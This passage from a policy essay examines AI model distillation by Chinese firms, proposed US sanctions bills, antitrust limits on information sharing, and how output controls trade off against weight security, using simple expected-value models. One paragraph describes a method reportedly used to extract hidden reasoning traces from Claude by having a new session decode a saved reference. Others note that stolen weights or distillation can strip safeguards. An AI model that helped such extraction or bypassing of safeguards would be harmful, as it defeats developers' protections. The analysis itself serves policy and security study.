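| BLADE Act (S. 5252) | Public list; mandatory penalties unless waived | Introduced on 5 August; sent to the Senate Banking Committee |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Voluntary standards against distillation | Proposed in October |
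| China FIREWALL Act | Ban on federal use of Chinese models | Introduced on 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | Ban on Defense Department use | Not law in mid-October |
| Entity List entry for DeepSeek | Export restrictions | Approved by officials in 2025, then held back |
| Overseas computing rule | Licences for access to advanced US chips abroad | In force since 19 November |

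### Retaliation and American users of Chinese models

China could answer sanctions by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has done before. Just Security considers this a greater danger than action against American AI companies, because those companies sell little in China and the US has no meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths. It recommends tying each penalty to documented conduct and preparing for shortages. The decision to hold back the DeepSeek listing suggests that the administration takes the risk seriously.

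Sanctions could also hurt Americans who build on Chinese open-weight models. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in July that US companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. In *The distillation panic* (Interconnects, May 2026), Lambert warns that new rules could make these models legally risky even without banning them. Large companies could probably handle the extra legal work, but academics and small developers might not. He estimates that it would take at least six months to build American replacements and win users for them, by which time many researchers would have moved elsewhere.

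Lambert reports that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. If those came from companies on the Senate's list, Section 1651 might require the Defense Department to avoid Nemotron, even though Nvidia is an American company and used freely published weights.

Under the BLADE Act's mandatory sanctions, if the Commerce Department confirmed Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba, the president would have to block the property of one of China's largest companies or explain to Congress why not. The president would probably issue a waiver, which would weaken the threat of sanctions against other companies.

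### The dispute over the term "distillation attack"

Lambert calls "distillation attack" a "horrible term" because it applies the name of a normal technique to fraud and hacking. He agrees that developers should be able to stop outsiders from extracting hidden reasoning or using false identities, but he would call these acts "jailbreaking" or "abuse". He fears that policymakers who know only the phrase will see all distillation as close to a crime.

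It is hard to say what counts as distillation. A developer might use a GPT model to write training examples for a small program that turns PDFs into text, use that program to process millions of documents, and train a new model on the results. Lambert asks whether the final model is distilled from GPT. American companies also distill each other's models. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

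The BLADE Act partly addresses Lambert's concern, since it describes authorised training as legitimate research and excludes it from the definition. But Lambert argues that developers' terms forbid much ordinary distillation and that developers rarely enforce those terms. Fedasiuk would punish industrial-scale fraud without restricting distillation itself, which fits the evidence against the Chinese companies better than the bill's third condition does. Anthropic's most serious allegations involve fake accounts, stolen keys and shell companies, so a narrower definition would still cover them.

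Lambert also relays Kevin Xu's argument that cutting companies off from distillation could help the US for a while but produce stronger competitors later, because companies that depend on distillation may never learn the methods they would need to take the lead. This is speculative, but it is a reason not to judge sanctions only by their effect on the next model.

### The charge of hypocrisy

US developers trained their models on other people's work, often without permission. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over allegations that it had downloaded about 500,000 books from pirate libraries. When it accused the Chinese companies in February 2026, many commentators found the complaint hard to take seriously. Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", although his own company had distilled OpenAI's models.

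Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to evade explicit restrictions, and that authors can sue American developers in US courts. The settlement supports the point about lawsuits, since Anthropic has no comparably effective way to make DeepSeek pay. The point about fraudulent accounts is less convincing, because downloading pirated books isn't an innocent mistake either.

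Its main answer is that the government's interest does not depend on whether American companies behaved well. If extracted skills reach China's armed forces, the harm is the same whatever Anthropic did to authors. This argument is a good defence of government action, but it does not support the companies' claim to have been uniquely wronged. It also has little to do with theft, since a Chinese company that distilled Claude with Anthropic's permission could create the same military risk.

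### How far antitrust law limits cooperation

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, which makes it harder for AI companies to share information about suspicious accounts. Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that the companies already shared some information about distillation under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. She understood from private conversations that their lawyers advised them to limit this sharing because it might create antitrust liability. She did not cite a case in which a court or regulator had objected, so the companies seem to limit sharing mainly out of legal caution.

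The caution has some basis. The 2015 law protects companies that exchange information about cybersecurity threats, but its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service. Details of a stolen API key should therefore be safer to share than a list of genuine customers whose prompts look like distillation. Competitors would take a bigger risk by agreeing to refuse the same customers, which could look like a boycott. Each company can reduce this risk by deciding for itself whom to ban.

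Toner asked the Justice Department to publish guidance confirming that companies may coordinate their defences. In July a bipartisan group that included Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks planned a bill with an antitrust exemption to allow this, according to International Business Times' *U.S. Companies Claim China Is Using Their Tech To Build AI Models* (2026). The BLADE Act would instead create a confidential channel through which developers could report campaigns to the Commerce Department. Developers would not need to contact competitors directly, but the bill contains no antitrust exemption and does not require the department to warn other developers.

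## What output controls mean for protecting weights

A company that wants an American model's abilities could also steal the model's weights. Identity checks, ownership rules and hidden reasoning traces would make no difference then, because the company would run the model on its own machines and need no account. Output controls are therefore less useful when developers protect their weights poorly, and protecting weights is less useful when outputs already give away much of what the model can do.

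### Stolen weights compared with collected outputs

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, sets out the main case for weight security. It argues that weights combine everything expensive about a model: computing power, training data and improvements in method. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A company that wants to reproduce such a model has to pay for all of this, while a thief needs only knowledge of its architecture (its basic design), which the weights may reveal, and chips to run it, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

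Toner told the Senate that weights are widely considered the most important intellectual property for AI companies to protect. Distillation gives a rival much less than stealing the weights would. Sokhansanj points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) that a distiller never enters the developer's systems, so the model remains a "black box".

| | Stolen weights | Outputs collected through an API |
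|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The whole model, including abilities the thief has not tested | Skills the distiller asks about, and some general reasoning |
| Time | Usable as soon as the thief can run it | Weeks or months of collecting, filtering and training |
| Cost | The theft, then chips to run the model | Accounts and answers, plus training the distiller's own model |
| Modification | The thief can retrain the model itself | The distiller can change only the student |
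| Reasoning traces | All of them | Summaries, and whatever the distiller can extract by trickery |
| The developer's next model | Requires another theft | Available on release, if access continues |

A thief could also use the stolen model to generate as much training data as its chips allowed, with reasoning traces and the probability of every token. Theft therefore provides the benefits of distillation without the risk of a ban. The main obstacle is getting enough chips to run a very large model, which is hard for Chinese companies under export controls.

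Anthropic reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek and Moonshot had obtained Claude's full hidden reasoning traces. Sokhansanj had written in July that there was no evidence of distillers doing this. The companies saved the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its raw reasoning, opened a new session and got Claude to convert the reference back into text. This gave them one trace at a time, but did not give them the model's weights.

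Another important difference is that stealing a model's weights bypasses its safeguards. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Someone who stole Fable's weights could run the model without passing any requests to Opus 4.8, and would have at least the abilities that Mythos customers get. A distiller who uses Fable sees only the answers that the safeguards let through.

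It is less clear whether a model's safeguards transfer when a company distills it. Anthropic says they do not. The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious, warning that distillers can copy a model's core abilities "without necessarily replicating" its safety measures. Sokhansanj wants the US government to test this. The answer probably depends on the distiller, because a model trained on Claude's refusals may learn to refuse too, but a company can leave those examples out.

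### Distillation in RAND's security framework

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from stolen passwords and bribery to armed break-ins. It described five levels of security. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 should stop most professional hackers who attack opportunistically, and level 3 should stop criminal groups and dishonest employees. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, and level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 RAND considered level 5 impossible with existing technology.

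RAND counts distillation among its 38 methods of stealing a model, because a good enough imitation could be as useful as the original. Toner disagrees that distillation can amount to stealing a model, and the experience of 2026 supports her. Distillation seems to have saved Chinese companies time without giving them a copy of Claude. RAND's security level 3 includes a basic output control, a limit on how many requests a customer can make with the same credentials. Distillers who use thousands of accounts can easily get around this limit.

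In a related method, model extraction, an attacker tries to work out the weights themselves from a model's answers. Researchers have used ordinary API access to recover one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices, which convert between tokens and numbers. RAND's experts disagreed about how feasible it is to extract a whole model, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. If extraction became practical, limiting outputs would directly protect weights.

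US companies have invested heavily in protecting weights, but distillation gets around these defences, as CNAS points out. For example, RAND's level 4 includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. Suppose a server writes 5,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, or about 1.7 gigabytes a day. If the hardware allows twice that rate, a thief would need more than two years to copy a three-terabyte file through it. But a dataset the size of the one DeepSeek used for its distilled R1 models would take only about ten days at the server's normal speed. The limit can't block this text, because sending text to customers is the server's job. (RAND's experts also argued about whether such limits would work against theft, and whether they would harm legitimate use.)

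### If outputs leak abilities anyway

Rivals can already learn so much from outputs that weight security might seem to matter less than it used to. To test this, suppose a rival is four months behind with access to a developer's outputs and would be seven months behind without it. Suppose also that stealing the weights would let it catch up at once.

| | Weights secure | Weights stolen |
|---|---|---|
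| Outputs available | 4 months behind | Level |
| Outputs blocked | 7 months behind | Level |

While outputs are available, weight security protects a lead of four months instead of seven. The argument is therefore partly right, but weight security keeps more than half of its value. It would be pointless only if a rival could catch up completely from outputs alone. That may nearly be possible in a narrow skill such as competition mathematics, but probably not across a broad range of skills, given Epoch AI's estimate of what distillation saves.

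The argument doesn't apply to an unreleased model. Nobody outside the company can collect the model's outputs, so weight security protects the whole lead. Measuring the lead in months also leaves out the danger of misuse. A criminal group with stolen weights could use the model's hacking skills immediately, whereas a group that had only collected outputs would first need to train its own model.

### If weights are insecure anyway

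The opposite argument is that controlling outputs is pointless until weights are secure. It would be correct if theft were certain. If there is a probability $q$ that the rival steals the weights whatever the developer does about outputs, blocking outputs increases the rival's expected lag by

$$(1-q)\times7-(1-q)\times4=3(1-q)\ \text{months}$$

Blocking outputs adds 2.7 months at a 10% risk of theft, 1.5 months at 50%, and about nine days at 90%. Output controls therefore remain useful unless the developer's security is very poor.

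Output controls and weight security also stop different people. Many companies can buy access through a reseller, but few can take several terabytes from a well-defended network unnoticed. The thefts that Toner described to the Senate involved secrets other than weights: a hacker read internal messages at OpenAI in 2023, Linwei Ding took files from Google, and hackers seized four terabytes of data from the training-data supplier Mercor. RAND cites leaks of weights from Meta and Mistral. China is not known to have stolen a leading US model's weights, but that is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

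The argument is more persuasive about dangerous skills than about competition. Anthropic can improve Fable's safeguards if someone gets around them, but it can't add safeguards to a stolen copy, so a single theft would permanently defeat that model's safeguards.

### Whether blocking outputs encourages theft

A third argument is that a company has more reason to steal a model's weights when it can no longer buy the model's outputs. In the example, the rival gains four months from theft while outputs are available and seven months, or 75% more, once the developer blocks them.

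Let $p$ be the chance that an attempted theft succeeds, $G$ the number of months it would gain, $v$ the value of each month to the rival and $C$ the cost of trying, including any expected punishment. The rival has a financial reason to try if

$$p\,G\,v>C$$

Suppose that each month gained is worth $50 million, an attempt costs $50 million and the chance of success is 20%. While outputs are available, the expected gain is 0.2 × 4 × $50 million, or $40 million, which is less than the attempt costs. After the developer blocks outputs, the expected gain rises to 0.2 × 7 × $50 million, or $70 million, and the attempt becomes worthwhile. To make theft unprofitable again, the developer would have to reduce the chance of success to about 14%.

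Whatever a month is worth, the developer has to cut the chance of success by three-sevenths, or about 43%, to leave the rival no more tempted than before. Blocking outputs therefore makes weight security more important, and a developer should ideally improve both together.

The argument does not show that developers should leave outputs open. Even if blocking them were certain to provoke an attempt at theft, the rival's expected lag would be

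$$7(1-p)\ \text{months}$$

If the theft has a 20% chance of success, the expected lead is 5.6 months, still longer than four. Blocking outputs would shorten the expected lead only if the theft had more than a 43% chance of success. However, a developer that worries mainly about misuse might reasonably prefer a shorter lead to a 20% chance that someone else gets a model without safeguards.

The effect on real rivals may be smaller than in this example. A state intelligence service has good reason to steal the best model whether or not Chinese companies can buy its outputs. CNAS describes industrial espionage and distillation as parallel Chinese efforts. A company might also respond to a block by trying to steal ideas instead of weights. Toner notes that a valuable training secret may fit in one sentence.

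Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues studied this problem in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a follow-up to RAND's 2024 report. They cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a year of progress cuts the computing power needed by a factor of nearly three, similar to what distillation might save. According to the paper, ideas are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across documents, conversations and people's memories. A developer that blocks outputs and locks up its weights could still lose much of its lead if its ideas leak.

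### If a near-equal open-weight model exists

The example so far assumes that the rival has nothing better to start from than its own model. But if someone else publishes the weights of a strong model, the rival can download it and will never be further behind than that model is. If the best open-weight model is $m$ months behind the developer, the rival's lag in months is the smaller of 4 and $m$ while outputs are available, and the smaller of 7 and $m$ once the developer blocks them.

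| Best open-weight model | Rival's lag with outputs | Rival's lag without outputs | Months gained by blocking outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None close enough to matter | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 months behind | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 months behind | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 month behind | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As open-weight models catch up, output controls lose their value before weight security does. If an open-weight model is four months behind, blocking outputs achieves nothing, but weight security still protects a four-month lead. If it is only one month behind, stealing the weights would gain a rival just one month, so weight security has little competitive value either. The third argument also loses its force, because blocking outputs no longer increases the reward for theft.

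In July 2026 observers put Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, about four months behind the best US models. If Moonshot needed American outputs to get that close, blocking them would still be useful, because it would hold back Moonshot's next model and everyone who planned to download it. The table's conclusion is safe only if the open-weight model's developer doesn't depend on the outputs in question.

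This also means that a partial block may fail. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can freely distill from the result. If seven companies try to get around a developer's controls, and the controls stop each of them 90% of the time, the chance of stopping all seven is only

$$0.9^7\approx48\%$$

assuming that their chances are independent. One success is enough if the successful company publishes its weights.

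An open-weight model may also be close to the best closed models in some skills and far behind in others. Sokhansanj suggests testing whether existing open-weight models already give people the same dangerous abilities as distilled ones. If they do in a particular subject, restricting answers about it mostly inconveniences honest customers. Restrictions are easier to justify in subjects where the best closed models are still well ahead.

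### Keeping the best model from the public

A developer can also prevent most distillation by not selling a model to the public. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic offered a preview of Claude Mythos only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic was worried about hacking, not distillation, and that OpenAI was planning a similar limited release. About 150 organisations received the preview and reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*.

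By September Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5. A large campaign would be difficult. Alibaba's campaign against Claude peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, which would mean nearly 20,000 extra exchanges a day from each of 150 organisations, all of them known to Anthropic.

But distillers may also have had little reason to try. Claude's Opus models were much easier to reach, through resellers. From 9 June, companies could get answers from the model behind Mythos 5 by using Fable 5, except on restricted subjects. Mythos Preview was therefore clearly ahead of Anthropic's publicly sold models for only about nine weeks. The absence of attempts in that period does not show how well limited release would work if a developer kept its best model restricted for a year.

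Access to Mythos was also less secure than Anthropic intended. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and kept using it regularly, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg doesn't accuse them of distillation, and a few people are unlikely to have matched Alibaba's volume without being noticed. But even a small dataset can be valuable, and a determined company might gain access in a similar way.

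Even a perfect restriction only delays rivals. In the example, the rival is four months behind if it can use outputs as soon as the model comes out. If the developer holds the model back for two months, the lag might grow to six months, but it can't exceed the seven months the rival would need without outputs. Rivals can also develop the same abilities in other ways. In late September, less than six months after the Mythos preview, Anthropic warned that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos in hacking, even though Anthropic had seen nobody distill Mythos.

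Limited release could also make weights easier to protect. RAND notes that commercial models have to be constantly available online, which limits how far developers can isolate them. A model with 150 customers could run on fewer machines, managed by fewer people. Anthropic mostly gave up this advantage when it released Fable 5, because the servers that run Fable have to hold the same underlying model.

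Restricting a model to a few organisations has a high commercial cost. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* If 300,000 business customers each spent $1,000 a month on it, Anthropic would earn $300 million a month. To earn as much from 150 organisations, it would need $2 million a month from each. These spending figures are illustrative, but they help explain why a company would not want to keep its best model restricted for long.

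Limiting a model to selected customers also harms the public. Small companies and independent researchers may need a strong model to find flaws in their own software, but are unlikely to be selected. Anthropic was working on a programme to give more vetted users access to Mythos 5, but had no clear timeline, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 reduces this harm considerably because its safeguards intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, although Anthropic acknowledges that they sometimes catch harmless requests.

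If developers kept their best models entirely to themselves, outsiders would also know less about what AI can do. Toner warned the Senate that companies increasingly use unreleased models for their own research, and that this could speed up AI development out of public view. She argued that companies should not use intellectual property protection as an excuse to withhold information about risks. A developer could withhold a model from distillers and still share the model's test results with the government or an independent auditor.

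### Whether developers tightened weight security after R1

OpenAI tightened its internal security in 2025, partly because of R1. The details come from a July 2025 Financial Times report, summarised by several other outlets, that relied on unnamed people close to the company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft by Chinese* (2025) describes stricter controls on sensitive information and more thorough vetting of staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying* reports that, to protect weights, OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved an internet connection.

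One person close to OpenAI's security team, quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, said the DeepSeek episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous". But City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* says the changes had been months in the making and escalated after R1. OpenAI had already used one of the measures, "information tenting", while developing o1, which it released four months before R1. Employees could discuss the project only with colleagues also cleared for it. US authorities had also warned technology start-ups in 2024 about foreign attempts to steal their data.

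These measures could not have prevented what OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of doing, because offline systems and biometric locks don't stop a customer from collecting answers through an API. OpenAI may have concluded from R1 that Chinese companies were close enough behind to make good use of any secret they obtained. It also introduced identity checks for API customers that April, so it strengthened both kinds of protection within a few months. Under the third argument, developers should do both, though there is no evidence that OpenAI expected its output controls to encourage theft.

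Evidence about other developers is thinner. CNAS mentions that US companies in general run programmes against dishonest employees and invest in cybersecurity, but doesn't say when these efforts began or link them to DeepSeek. RAND points to a different motive, the developers' own safety policies. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that called for stronger safety measures, including security, as its models became more dangerous, and OpenAI published a similar one that December. Anthropic therefore would have had reason to improve its weight security even without R1.
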